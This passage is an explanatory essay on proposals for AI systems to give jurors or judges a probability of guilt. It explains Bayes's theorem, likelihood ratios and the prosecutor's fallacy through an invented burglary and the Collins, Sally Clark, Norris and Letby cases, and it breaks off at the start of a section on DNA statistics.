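# Should AI systems give jurors or judges a numerical probability of guilt?

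## The proposal, and the ideas needed to judge it

In a contested criminal trial, the person or body that decides what happened is called the fact-finder. Depending on the country and the charge, this may be a jury, a judge or a panel of judges and lay people. Some researchers have proposed that an artificial intelligence (AI) system should help the fact-finder by reading or scoring the evidence and returning a probability that the accused is guilty. At least one prototype exists, a model called JusticeBRD. According to the legal-technology research project COHUBICOL, its makers hoped to reduce wrongful convictions by giving juries a verdict with a degree of certainty.

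The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) traces the use of probability theory on trial evidence back to Bernoulli in 1713. The modern argument began around 1970, when Finkelstein and Fairley explained how a theorem of probability could help courts weigh evidence, and Tribe replied by attacking "trial by mathematics". Legal probabilism, as the programme is now called, remains a minority view among legal scholars.

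### Five numbers about one burglary

Take an invented case. One night a burglar forces the back door of a house, takes a laptop and leaves a shoe mark on the kitchen floor. A neighbour sees a man walking away towards a nearby estate. Police charge Reed, who lives on the estate and has two earlier convictions for theft. He owns two pairs of shoes, and the soles of one pair match the mark in pattern and size. Reed says he was at home asleep. A computer might report any of these numbers about the case:

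| Number | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 200 | The share of men's shoes in the area that would leave a mark like this one |
| 100 | How many times more probable the mark is if Reed was the burglar than if another man was |
| 80% | The probability that Reed committed the burglary, given all the evidence |
| 70% | The probability that a jury would convict Reed |
| 45% | The probability that police will arrest Reed for some new offence within two years |

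The proposal concerns the 80%, the probability of guilt. People often take the other four for it, and each mistake has its own cause.

The 1 in 200 figure describes shoes, so it would be the same even if Reed had been abroad that night. The equivalent figure for DNA is the random match probability, the probability that an unrelated person picked at random would have the profile found at the scene. It can be 1 in 100 million or lower. When the figure is that small, people are tempted to think the chance of innocence is equally small, a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

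The 100 is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an item of evidence on the prosecution's account divided by its probability on the defence's. If Reed was the burglar, the probability of the mark is about 1/2, because he had two pairs of shoes and had to choose this one. If another man was the burglar, the probability of such a mark is 1/200. Dividing 1/2 by 1/200 gives 100. The ratio therefore depends on the defence's account. If Reed had fitted cupboards in that kitchen the day before, his shoe mark would be about as probable if he were innocent as if he were guilty. The ratio would fall to about 1 and the mark would be very weak evidence, even though the shoes would be just as rare.

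Linking a trace to a person also falls short of proving guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts claims at a trial into three levels: the source of a trace (Reed's shoe left the mark), the activity behind it (Reed walked across the kitchen that night) and the offence (Reed is guilty of burglary). Forensic numbers mostly concern the source. Even a perfect match does not show how the trace got there, and the law on burglary also requires that the person had no right to be in the house and had a guilty purpose.

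The 70% is a forecast about jurors. A system that learns from past verdicts learns what juries tend to do, including their errors and their acquittals of people they suspected but thought the proof too weak to convict. Law firms already use AI to predict the outcome of jury trials, according to a lawyer interviewed for the ABA Journal's *Judged by an Algorithm*. In China, defence lawyers can use a tool called Fa Xiaotao to calculate how often similar cases were won and lost, according to *China*, the Blavatnik School of Government's survey of AI in that country's criminal justice system. People can easily mistake such a forecast for a probability of guilt because past verdicts are the most readily available record of who was guilty.

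The 45% is a prediction about the future, and Reed's old convictions raise it whether or not he went near the house. This is the kind of number that courts actually receive, and Buckland, in *AI, Judges and Judgement*, calls it the best-known use of predictive algorithms in court. Judges consult such scores when they set bail, pass sentence or consider parole. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge had not violated the defendant's right to due process by considering a score from a program named COMPAS at sentencing. More than 60 jurisdictions in the United States use some pretrial risk tool, according to the Bail Project, a charity cited by the ABA Journal. People who say that American courts already let algorithms judge defendants usually mean these tools, none of which estimates whether the defendant committed the crime charged.

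### What courts receive today

As of early December 2026, no court is publicly known to give its fact-finders a machine's probability of guilt. China's courts have gone furthest with AI in criminal cases. In 2017, courts in Shanghai began testing a system to catch weak evidence before it led to a wrongful conviction. *AI takes a look at legal evidence* (Zhou, 2017) reported that the system reviewed 60 cases in its first month and correctly identified 48 flaws.

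The Shanghai system, known as "206", has since grown. Wu and Lin (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, describe a tool that finds similar past cases, suggests whether to detain a suspect and predicts the likely sentence from more than 50 variables. The predicted sentence assumes a conviction, so it is not a judgment of guilt, though it can look like one. The other Chinese court tools in the Blavatnik School of Government survey check that the file contains the required evidence, recommend a sentence, or warn a judge whose sentence differs too much from the predicted one.

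The newest Chinese system, in Shenzhen, covers criminal as well as civil and administrative cases. By September 2026 it had assisted in more than 600,000 cases and was being tested in 23 courts across 11 provinces, according to 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026). The South China Morning Post lists case filing, review, hearings and document preparation among the system's tasks. Caixin Global (2026) reported that China's top judge, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that the technology must stay "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

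Proposals elsewhere are more modest. The British government plans to test AI assistants for Crown Court judges, who hear the serious criminal cases in England and Wales. The assistants would analyse case material, research the law and identify cases ready for trial (Scottish Legal News, *England*). Prosecutors in Salt Lake County, Utah, use AI to review evidence (KSL, *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence*, October 2026). Russia aims to have AI in 95% of its courts by 2030 but would leave final decisions to judges (Герцен, 2026, *Верховные суды России и Китая договорились о совместном внедрении ИИ*). Canada's judicial council updated its AI guidelines in October 2026 (Salyzyn, 2026, *Summarize This?*). No Canadian government has yet passed a law on AI in the criminal courts, according to the Law Commission of Ontario's final report (summarised in So, 2026, *Law Commission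 pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice*).

The absence of any public sign that courts use such a number is weaker evidence for some countries than for others. Wu and Lin found that defence lawyers in Shanghai have no access to the 206 system and often do not know it is being used, while the companies behind it claim trade secrecy. If such a court showed a number only to the judge, outsiders might not learn of it for some time.

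### Who decides, and who has to prove what

In England, the United States and Canada, a jury decides the facts in many of the serious cases that go to trial. The judge rules on the law, decides which evidence the jury may hear and instructs the jurors, who then deliberate in private and normally give no reasons for their verdict. Lesser cases go to a judge or magistrates without a jury. In the Netherlands, professional judges decide all criminal cases without juries. In German courts, lay and professional judges often sit, deliberate and vote together.

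In a jury trial, the judge can examine the 80% figure and keep it from the jurors, but a judge sitting alone has already seen any figure they exclude. But a judge who relies on the figure usually has to justify doing so in written reasons, which an appeal court can read. If a jury convicts Reed because a screen showed 80%, no one outside the jury room might ever learn of it.

The prosecution carries the burden of proof in all these systems. It must prove that Reed committed the burglary, and Reed does not have to prove that he was asleep. (There are exceptions. In English law, for instance, a defendant who pleads insanity has to prove it.) If the evidence leaves the fact-finder with a reasonable doubt, the verdict must be not guilty, even when the fact-finder thinks that the accused probably did it. Neubauer and Thompson (2025), in *AI at Trial and on Appeal*, quote a Canadian judgment that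 calls a trial a search for truth and adds that a criminal court searches in order to determine whether guilt is established beyond a reasonable doubt. How probable guilt is and whether it has been proved beyond a reasonable doubt are slightly different questions. Using the first to settle the second requires a view about how high the probability must be, which is disputed.

Under the presumption of innocence, the law treats the accused as innocent until the prosecution has met its burden of proof, so the fact-finder may not hold the arrest or the charge against them. This is a simple instruction to give jurors but a hard one to program. Suppose that seven in ten past defendants in burglary cases were guilty. A system that learned from their files might start Reed at a 70% probability of guilt before it had considered the shoe mark or the neighbour. That could be statistically sensible, since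 police do not choose suspects at random, but it would count the charge against him, which the law forbids. Starting him at zero would not work either, because under Bayes' rule no evidence could then raise the probability.

### From evidence to a probability

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. For any two propositions A and B, the probability of A given B is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that B is true:

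Pr(A | B) = Pr(A and B) / Pr(B)

The order matters in a conditional probability, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. If a die came up even, the probability that it was a 2 is one in three, but if it was a 2, it is certain to be even. Likewise, the probability of the shoe mark given that Reed is innocent differs from the probability that Reed is innocent given the shoe mark. A court wants the second probability, but forensic science mostly supplies the first.

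Bayes's theorem connects the two, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the chances for something with the chances against it, so a probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. In this form the theorem reads:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds of guilt before the fact-finder takes a given item of evidence into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Suppose the neighbour's description fits Reed and 25 other men on the estate, with nothing to favour one of them over another, and suppose the burglar was one of these men and left the mark. Reed's prior odds are then 1 to 25. The likelihood ratio for the shoe mark is 100, so:

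posterior odds = 100 × 1/25 = 4, or 4 to 1

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability, so odds of 4 become 4/5, or 80%, the figure in the table. This conversion works only if the two accounts being compared cover every possibility, as "Reed did it" and "Reed did not do it" do. It would not work for "Reed did it" and "his brother did it", because a stranger might have done it.

If the neighbour's description were vaguer and fitted 400 other men, the prior odds would fall to 1 to 400 and the posterior odds to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Reed would go from probably guilty to probably innocent, even though the mark on the floor and the laboratory's work were the same. Anyone who reports a probability of guilt therefore has to take a position on the prior odds, which an expert who reports only a likelihood ratio can leave to the court. If the prior odds were zero, as a literal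 reading of the presumption of innocence might suggest, the posterior odds would be zero whatever the likelihood ratio, and no evidence could ever convict anyone.

Most legal probabilists take a probability of guilt to be a degree of belief based on the evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On that reading, the 80% describes how strongly the available evidence supports Reed's guilt, even though Reed either burgled the house or did not. New evidence, such as a record showing that Reed's phone was at home all night, would lower the figure.

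### The case for giving the number

The proposal is motivated by inconsistency, error and bias in human decisions. Buckland, a former British justice minister who has also sat as a part-time criminal judge, cites a study of American asylum decisions in which one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Asylum cases are not criminal trials, and the two judges may have seen somewhat different applicants, but differences between the cases probably don't explain the whole gap. The ABA Journal cites research by the psychologist and lawyer Shari Seidman Diamond in which jurors misunderstood their instructions in 17% of cases. Nordstrom writes in *The future of automated justice* that different juries often reach different verdicts on the same facts. In Raconteur, a British business magazine, an advocate of AI writes that some jurors in rape trials may arrive believing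 that the woman was partly to blame, and argues that people can never rid themselves of such bias.

None of this shows that a machine would do better. Buckland warns that a system trained on past decisions can learn the prejudice in them, and that the resulting bias may be harder to detect than a judge's own. The human record does show that the proposal should be compared with real juries and judges, who already form some impression of how likely guilt is and rarely have to explain how they reached it.

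Set out in full, the case for giving fact-finders the number has five premises:

1. The evidence in a criminal case can be combined into one defensible number.
2. An AI system can produce that number accurately, and people can check that it does.
3. The criminal standard of proof can be expressed as a probability.
4. Fact-finders who are told the number decide better than those who are not.
5. The accused can challenge the number fairly.

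If all five are true, a court that withholds the number accepts wrongful convictions and mistaken acquittals that it could have avoided.

Each premise has some support. Jurors have to combine the shoe mark, the neighbour and Reed's alibi, and Bayes's theorem is at least a consistent way to do it. Researchers have extended the method to complicated cases with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show how a large set of uncertain propositions bear on one another.

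Eugene Volokh, a law professor, told the ABA Journal that the key is a credible way to compare AI and human judges on the same facts, and that many people would switch to AI if it matched or beat human judges in blind comparisons. His test measures the quality of decisions. A probability must also be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the defendants to whom the system gives 80% should turn out to be guilty. Checking this requires some way other than the verdict to find out which of those defendants were guilty.

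The premise about the standard of proof matters because a juror who hears "80%" needs to know what to do with it. If proof beyond reasonable doubt means a definite probability, say 95%, then 80% is a reason to acquit Reed. If the standard doesn't correspond to any probability, the juror has a precise figure but no threshold to compare it with.

The premise about better decisions depends on how people use the number as well as on its accuracy. Even an accurate number could do harm if jurors gave it too much weight, or counted the shoe mark twice, once as part of the 80% and again when they thought about the shoes.

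In principle, the proposal may help most with fair challenge. Reed's lawyer cannot challenge a prejudice that a juror never voices, but could in theory go through a calculation step by step, dispute the figure of 25 other men and show the jury how the result changes if the figure is 400. To do this, the defence needs access to the system and the means to test it, which the defence lawyers Wu and Lin describe do not have.

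One objection applies even if all five premises are true. The argument counts a decision as better when it is more often correct. But a jury scholar writing in the Cobb County Courier's *AI is showing up in court cases* holds that jurors also give a verdict its legitimacy, because they have to struggle with the gravity of finding a person guilty, and that weighing evidence is hard to reduce to a score. On this view, a jury that convicted Reed because the screen showed a high enough number would have failed at part of its job even if he did it.

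## The prosecutor's fallacy in the Collins and Sally Clark cases

A prosecutor would commit the prosecutor's fallacy by telling Reed's jury that, because only 1 in 200 local men's shoes would leave such a mark, there is only a 1 in 200 chance that another man was the burglar, and so Reed is 99.5% likely to be guilty. On the earlier figures, the chance that another man did it was 20% or 80%, depending on how many men fitted the neighbour's description.

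The prosecutor's fallacy is the mistake of treating Pr(E | I), the probability of the evidence if the accused is innocent, as if it were Pr(I | E), the probability that the accused is innocent given the evidence. This leaves out both the prior odds and the probability of the evidence if the accused is guilty.

Witnesses in the same trials often make one of two other errors when they estimate Pr(E | I). They use a figure that has no data behind it, or they multiply the probabilities of events that are not independent. Correcting these errors gives a better value for Pr(E | I), but a juror who reads that value as the chance of innocence still commits the fallacy, so the 99.5% would be wrong even if it were based on a perfect survey of local shoes.

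The general rule for multiplying probabilities is:

Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B | A)

If A makes no difference to the probability of B, the two are independent, and Pr(B | A) equals Pr(B). The probability of both is then Pr(A) × Pr(B), which is known as the product rule. For example, the chance of rolling two 2s with a die is 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36. The rule can give the wrong answer when A and B are not independent. If a quarter of men have a moustache, a tenth have a beard, and every bearded man also has a moustache, the share with both is 1 in 10, but the product rule gives 1 in 40.

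### People v. Collins

The moustache and the beard come from *People v. Collins* (Sullivan, 1968), a robbery case that reached the Supreme Court of California. In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Brooks saw a young blond woman running away. John Bass, who was watering his lawn at the end of the alley, saw a woman with a blond ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a moustache and a beard.

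Police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, a married couple with a yellow Lincoln. The identifications were weak. Brooks could not identify Janet and had never seen Malcolm, and Bass admitted that he had been uncertain at a police line-up, when Malcolm had no beard. To strengthen the case, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor from a state college, who explained the product rule. Asked whether he could give a probability for a car being yellow, the instructor said that he could not. The prosecutor then proposed the probabilities himself:

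| Characteristic | Assumed probability |
| --- | --- |
| Partly yellow car | 1/10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1/4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1/10 |
| Woman with blond hair | 1/3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1/10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1/1,000 |

The product of the six is 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor told the jurors that his estimates were conservative and that the real figure was "something like one in a billion". He invited them to use their own estimates instead. He also called reasonable doubt a "hackneyed" and "trite" concept, and the jury convicted.

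The Supreme Court reversed Malcolm's conviction, with one judge dissenting. (Janet had not appealed.) One ground was that the testimony lacked an adequate foundation in evidence or statistical theory. The prosecution had offered no data for any of the six figures. Sullivan doubted that anyone could compile such data, since no statistician could work out afterwards which cars and people might have been in the area. The prosecution also hadn't shown that the six characteristics were independent, although its own witness accepted that the product rule required this. If every bearded man had a moustache, for example, the figure for moustaches should be left out, and the product would be 1 in 3 million.

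The court's other ground would have applied even if the figures had been correct. The calculation distracted the jurors from weighing the evidence, and a defence lawyer untrained in mathematics could not effectively rebut it. At best, it measured how rare couples matching the description were, and it could not show which of the few such couples had robbed Brooks. Yet the prosecution invited the jury to infer that the chance that the Collinses were innocent was 1 in 12 million. This inference is a clear example of the prosecutor's fallacy, although the court did not use that phrase.

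In an appendix, the court showed how little the figure proved. Call the probability that a random couple has all the characteristics p, and the number of couples who might have been at the scene N. Take the prosecutor's p of 1/12,000,000 and suppose that N is 12 million. The probabilities are then very close to these, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718:

- no couple matches: (1 − p)^N ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.368
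- exactly one couple matches: N × p × (1 − p)^(N − 1) ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.368
- more than one couple matches: 1 − 2/e ≈ 0.264

The witnesses had seen a matching couple, so the first of these outcomes is ruled out. The remaining outcomes have a combined probability of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. The chance of a second matching couple, given that at least one exists, is therefore:

(1 − 2/e) / (1 − 1/e) ≈ 0.264 / 0.632 ≈ 0.418

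That is about 42%, though the court wrote "approximately 41 percent". The answer depends heavily on N, which the court admitted nobody could determine. With 6 million couples it would be about 23%, and with 1 million about 4%. Even 4% is far larger than 1 in 12 million.

The 42% is the chance that another couple also matched the description, not the chance that the Collinses were innocent. If exactly one other couple matched, and nothing else distinguished the two, the Collinses would still have had an even chance of being the robbers. The prosecutor's arithmetic also left out the other evidence. Malcolm had run out of the back door when the police arrived, and the couple, who had very little money, had paid $35 in traffic fines the day after the robbery. An estimate of their guilt would have to include these facts, the weak identifications and the couple's account of where they were.

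Sullivan's opinion also raises an objection that applies to any numerical probability of guilt. The chance that a witness is mistaken or lying "obviously cannot be quantified", he writes, so the number has to leave it out. If he is right, the evidence in most trials cannot be combined into one number, because most trials depend partly on whether to believe someone.

The court gave no argument for this beyond the word "obviously". A legal probabilist would answer that jurors who doubt Bass already have some degree of belief in his account, and that a rough figure for it is better than none. Suppose there was a 1 in 20 chance that he had misdescribed the couple. The match with his description could then hardly have brought the chance of innocence below a few per cent, however rare such couples were. The prosecutor could reach 1 in 12 million only by leaving witness error out of the calculation.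 But someone still has to supply the 1 in 20, and it is hard to see what data they would use to estimate it for a single witness who was watering his lawn at the time.

Sullivan also predicted that if an equation seemed to give a numerical index of guilt, "few juries could resist the temptation to accord disproportionate weight to that index". This was a judge's guess about psychology, but researchers have since tested it. It applies even more directly to an AI system's probability of guilt than to the figure in Collins, which only looked like one.

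An AI system that reported a real probability of guilt would at least spare jurors the step where the fallacy occurs, because it would already have combined the rarity of the evidence with the prior odds. That would have been an improvement in Collins. But the assumed factors would then be somewhere inside the program, whereas the Collins defence could see that the prosecutor had made up his numbers because the instructor admitted in front of the jury that he had none to offer.

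### One in 73 million

Sally Clark was an English solicitor whose two baby sons died suddenly, Christopher at 11 weeks in December 1996 and Harry at 8 weeks in January 1998. In November 1999 a jury convicted her, by ten votes to two, of murdering both. According to *Clark, R v* (Kay, 2003), the case depended mainly on disputed medical evidence, such as whether marks on Christopher's body were bruises. But the jury also heard a statistic from Sir Roy Meadow, a professor of paediatrics.

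The number came from a large study of sudden infant death syndrome, or cot death, in which a baby dies of unexplained natural causes. The researchers had estimated the risk for families with different characteristics. Nobody smoked in the Clark household, there was a wage coming in, and Clark was over 26. For such families the study put the risk at 1 in 8,543 births. Meadow told the jury that to find the chance of two cot deaths, "you have to multiply":

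1/8,543 × 1/8,543 ≈ 1/73,000,000

He added that, with about 700,000 births a year in Britain, this would happen by chance about once in a hundred years. He compared it to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National, a horse race, and winning four years running. If the chance of winning each year is 1 in 80, as he reckoned, the chance of four wins in a row is about 1 in 41 million. The judge warned the jurors that "we do not convict people in these courts on statistics".

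Squaring the figure assumes that a family that has lost one baby to cot death runs no greater risk with the next. In *Sally Clark Appeal*, written evidence for the defence, the statistician Dawid calls this an extreme assumption that needs justification. Brothers share genes and a home, and something in either may make cot death more likely. The study's three characteristics could not capture every such factor. A first death makes it more likely that one of the hidden factors is present, so the second baby's risk is higher.

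The correct way to calculate the probability of two cot deaths in a family is to multiply the probability of one by the probability of a second given the first. Dawid (2008), in *Statistics and the Law*, mentions studies that put the rate of a second cot death at 1 in 1,700. Those studies did not cover families exactly like the Clarks, but at that rate the probability would be about 1 in 14.5 million, five times as high as Meadow said.

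The 1 in 8,543 figure was itself less reliable than it looked. The study covered about 470,000 births and analysed 325 cot deaths in detail. Dawid's rough reconstruction suggests that perhaps four of those 325 babies came from families with none of the three risk factors. With so few cases, the true rate could easily have been three times as high, and squaring that rate gives about 1 in 9 million. The researchers had also chosen the three factors from the same data they used to calculate the risks, which tends to make a prediction look more accurate than it is. Their report warned that the figures left out other factors that might run in families, but the jury saw the table of figures without that warning.

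In January 2002, after Clark had lost her first appeal, the Royal Statistical Society, Britain's main professional body for statisticians, wrote to the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts. Its *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) called the calculation invalid and said the error almost certainly counted against the defendant. It also said that the once-a-century claim used all British births, although the 1 in 73 million figure applied only to families like the Clarks. The society asked the minister to take steps to ensure that only qualified statisticians presented statistical evidence.

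The letter separated these faults from the prosecutor's fallacy, which some newspapers had committed by reporting 1 in 73 million as the chance that the deaths were accidental. It is less clear whether anyone committed it at the trial. Meadow spoke of the chance "of the children dying naturally in these circumstances", which a juror could have taken to mean either how often two babies in such a family die of natural causes or how likely it was that these two had died that way.

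### Comparing two rare events

Dawid considered the bad multiplication much the smaller of the two problems. Even if 1 in 73 million had been exactly right, jurors might have reasoned that something so improbable could not have happened, so the babies must have been murdered. The same reasoning would show that they had not been murdered, because double murder is also extremely rare. Of the 649,489 babies born alive in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were later classed as murdered in their first year. Squaring 14/649,489, as Meadow squared the cot death figure, gives about 1 in 2 billion for two murders.

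Two babies had died, so something rare had certainly happened, and the probability of each explanation matters only relative to the other. Dawid illustrated this with invented figures: a 1 in 5 million chance of two cot deaths in a family like Clark's, and a 1 in 15 million chance of two murders. Among 150 million such families, about 30 would lose two babies to cot death and about 10 to murder. Clark's family would be one of these 40, so with no other evidence, the probability of murder would be 10/40, or 25%.

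The medical evidence then comes in as a likelihood ratio. Suppose that the doctors' findings had a probability of 1 in 20 if the babies were murdered and 1 in 100 if they died of cot death. The ratio is 5, so:

posterior odds = 5 × 1/3 = 5/3

Odds of 5 to 3 are a probability of 5/8, or 62.5%. At that probability, guilt is more likely than not but far from proven beyond reasonable doubt.

Dawid later did the calculation with the two squared figures from the actual case, 1 in 73 million for double cot death and 1 in 2 billion for double murder. These give odds of murder of 0.0365, or a probability of about 3.5%. This excludes any medical evidence, so it is comparable to the 25% in the earlier example, not the 62.5%. Multiplying the odds by the same invented medical ratio of 5 would raise the probability to about 15%.

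Dawid did not offer either set of figures as an estimate of Clark's guilt, and described the second calculation as at least as spurious as Meadow's. Squaring the murder rate assumes that a parent who has killed one child is no more likely than anyone else to kill another, which is hard to believe. Sesardic's *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?* criticises the statisticians' handling of the case, Dawid's included. Sesardic's own estimates make double murder about 25 times as probable as double cot death before the medical evidence. The three starting points lead to very different answers:

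| Starting figures | Odds of murder before medical evidence | Probability of murder before medical evidence | Probability with a medical ratio of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared rates from the case | about 1 to 27 | 3.5% | 15% |
| Dawid's invented figures | 1 to 3 | 25% | 62.5% |
| Sesardic's estimate | 25 to 1 | 96% | 99% |

All three rows use the same theorem and the same medical evidence. They differ only in the assumed ratio of double murders to double cot deaths. Both events are so rare that there is little data, and the records are only as reliable as the original decisions about why each baby died. Avoiding the prosecutor's fallacy therefore does not settle the probability of guilt. An AI system that gave Clark's jury a figure of 62.5% would have had to choose one of the three ratios or a value between them, and jurors could not have told from the figure which it had chosen.

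Some of Clark's supporters also made mistakes in their reasoning. Stephen Watkins, an epidemiologist writing in the British Medical Journal, argued that the court should ignore Christopher's death because it had drawn suspicion to Clark. That would have replaced the figure of 1 in 73 million with 1 in 8,543. Dawid replied that on this principle nobody could ever be convicted on the evidence that led to their arrest, and that Harry's death had aroused the suspicion anyway. Jurors would also still have had nothing to compare the new figure with.

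Every row of the table also depends on the assumption that cot death and murder were the only possibilities. One baby might have died of cot death and the other been killed, or either might have died of an illness the doctors missed. Clark was eventually freed because of evidence of an illness.

### What the appeal courts said

Clark's first appeal failed in October 2000. Two statisticians, Dawid and Ian Evett of the Forensic Science Service, had written reports for the defence, which asked the judges to hear both men in person. One judge refused, saying the point was "hardly rocket science". The court accepted that the 1 in 73 million figure was "no help" in deciding whether the deaths were natural. But it thought the rest of the case overwhelming, and held that any error in the statistics was of "minimal significance".

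The second appeal, in January 2003, depended on laboratory results that neither side's lawyers had seen at the trial. Alan Williams, the pathologist who examined Harry, had sent off samples on the day of the post-mortem. The laboratory found *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common bacterium that is sometimes lethal, in several places, including the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, which is normally sterile. Williams left the results out of all his statements. When the jurors asked whether there were blood tests for Harry, Williams was recalled to answer and still did not mention what the tests had found.

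A pathologist told the appeal court that an overwhelming infection was the most likely cause of Harry's death, but a specialist for the prosecution disagreed. The judges found the two equally impressive and did not have to choose between them, because the jury might have reached a different verdict if it had heard this evidence. If Harry might have died naturally, it was also unsafe to conclude that Christopher had been killed. The court quashed both convictions, and the prosecution did not ask for a retrial.

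The statistic was a secondary matter in the appeal, and the judges heard only brief argument on it, but Kay wrote that it should never have gone before the jury in the way that it did. He thought presenting it that way was tantamount to telling jurors that they could be almost sure of murder without considering anything else. With full argument, he wrote, the court would "in all probability" have treated the statistic as a separate reason to allow the appeal. Kay suspected that the racing comparison had a major effect on the jurors, but accepted that no one would ever know. *Clark, Sally*, a case summary by the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which sends possible miscarriages of justice back to the appeal courts, describes the statistical evidence as central to the prosecution's case.

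Even the 2003 judgment contains two errors about the figure of 1 in 73 million. The court wrote that the figure "grossly overstates the chance" of two natural deaths, when the objection was that it understated the chance. The court also argued that if the figure were right, a scheme to support parents after a cot death would be wasted effort. But those parents have already lost one baby, so the relevant figure is the risk to the next baby, which on Meadow's assumption would be 1 in 8,543 in a family like Clark's.

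These were experienced appeal judges, and the first court had two statisticians' reports. Their difficulties suggest that showing a machine's number only to judges would not be enough.

### Later cases

English courts knew about the fallacy before Clark's trial. Defendants in DNA cases had already won appeals because random match probabilities had been misinterpreted this way, and the Court of Appeal had issued guidelines for presenting DNA evidence. Judges were slower to recognise the same mistake in cot death cases. According to Dawid, the prosecution again relied mainly on the improbability of natural deaths, with Meadow as its witness, in the cases of Trupti Patel, whom a jury acquitted in June 2003, and Angela Cannings, who won her appeal that December. Both defences produced evidence of similar unexplained deaths in the mother's wider family, which suggested an inherited cause.

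More recent disputes have concerned nurses. When patients die on a ward and the same nurse is often on duty, prosecutors may argue that so many natural deaths would be too great a coincidence. In 2008 a jury convicted Colin Norris, a nurse in Leeds, of murdering four elderly patients and trying to murder a fifth by giving them insulin or a similar drug. All five had suffered severe hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar). The prosecution committed the prosecutor's fallacy if, as The Justice Gap's *‘Kafkaesque’: Colin Norris’s legal team on Court of Appeal* reports, it argued that the likelihood of four fatal episodes occurring randomly was "vanishingly small" and that they must therefore have been murder.

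The judges saw the case differently. In *Colin Campbell v R*, Macur, Irwin and Picken (2025) dismissed the latest appeal by Norris, who now uses the name Campbell, in June 2025. They quote a 2009 ruling in the case that rejected the inference from rarity to guilt. The ruling held that even if five natural cases in so small an area and so short a time would be "extraordinary", it did not follow that unnatural causes were certain or even more likely. The trial judge had repeatedly told the jurors to decide separately, for each patient, whether they could exclude natural causes.

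The 2009 ruling was right about certainty but went too far in excluding "more likely". If a cluster of such cases is much more probable when someone is injecting patients than when nobody is, the cluster does raise the probability of injection. The size of the increase depends on the prior odds, including how rare murderous nurses are. The fallacy is to consider only one side of that comparison, and a court can avoid it and still use the comparison. Dawid had written after the Clark case that it would be a great pity if courts responded by banishing statistical argument altogether.

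In March 2024, the Court of Appeal ruled that the prosecution in Norris's case could not use the rarity of such deaths to prove that he was responsible, and that he could not use evidence that they were more common to prove that he was not. Yet the review commission had sent the case back in 2021 partly because new experts said that hypoglycaemia in frail, elderly people was much more common than anyone had recognised at the trial.

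The jurors in 2008 seem to have noticed the gap. They sent a note asking whether non-diabetic patients at the Leeds teaching hospitals had had any more episodes of sudden, profound hypoglycaemia after 2002. The answer would have helped to show how often such episodes occurred without Norris. Neither side called evidence on the question, and the judge told the jurors not to consider it.

Macur and colleagues upheld the convictions on medical grounds. They found that natural hypoglycaemia usually responds to a little sugar, whereas these patients had relapsed after large doses of glucose, as people do after an insulin overdose. All the experts agreed that one of the five, Ethel Hall, had been given insulin, and the jury could treat that as relevant to the others. Norris's lawyers say the court's judgment omitted many of their arguments. The Justice Gap reported in October 2026 that a new BBC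 series also casts doubt on Hall's case, suggesting she may have been the victim of a medical mix-up.

The most prominent dispute is over Lucy Letby, a former nurse serving whole-life sentences for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others at a hospital in Chester. The prosecution alleged that she used several methods, including injections of air and insulin (Judiciary of England and Wales, *R v Letby*, 2024). At the start of the trial, prosecuting counsel showed the jury a chart of deaths and collapses that marked whether Letby was on duty (Wilby, *Palpable flaws in chief constables rebuttal letter to MP*, 2026). Private Eye notes that neither side called a statistical expert.

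A chart showing a nurse on duty at every suspicious event gives no probability like the 1 in 73 million in Sally Clark's case, but it can still lead jurors to think that an innocent nurse could not have been there every time. How much the chart proves depends on how the events were selected. Suppose a ward has 60 unexpected collapses in a year, and a nurse who works a third of the shifts is present for 20 of them, about as many as one would expect by chance. A chart of only those 20 would show her present at every one. Investigators can make this kind of selection unintentionally if they find a collapse more suspicious when they already know she was on duty.

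People disagree about whether anything like this happened in Letby's case. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS statement on the statistical aspects of the Lucy Letby case* acknowledges concerns among the society's members and refers to its 2022 report on how hard it is to interpret statistics in medical murder cases. Bridgehead Communications' *medical statistician* reports that press coverage in August 2026 of the MP David Davis's criticisms of the police included the claim that Jane Hutton, a medical statistician, had been asked to examine the increase in deaths and then stood down.

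Letby's convictions stand. She applied to the Criminal Cases Review Commission in February 2025, and her representatives were still sending it expert reports in January 2026, according to the commission's *Chair’s statement on Lucy Letby application review* (2026). In August 2026 the Metropolitan Police opened an investigation at the commission's direction. According to Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at*, the investigation is understood to concern a key prosecution witness's email, which differs from his trial evidence, and not the shift chart.

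## DNA statistics and the likelihood ratio for one item of evidence

Forensic DNA analysts multiply probabilities, as the prosecutor in Collins did, but they have data for each factor and can test whether the factors are independent. They also report a number for one item of evidence and leave the question of guilt to the court. Supporters of an AI probability of guilt sometimes point to DNA as proof that courts can handle such figures, so it matters what a DNA figure measures and how thoroughly laboratories have tested it.

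### From allele frequencies to a match probability

Analysts compare people at a small number of places on the chromosomes, called loci, where DNA varies from person to person. The variants at a locus are called alleles. Everyone has two alleles at each locus, one from each parent, and a DNA profile lists the pairs at all the loci tested.

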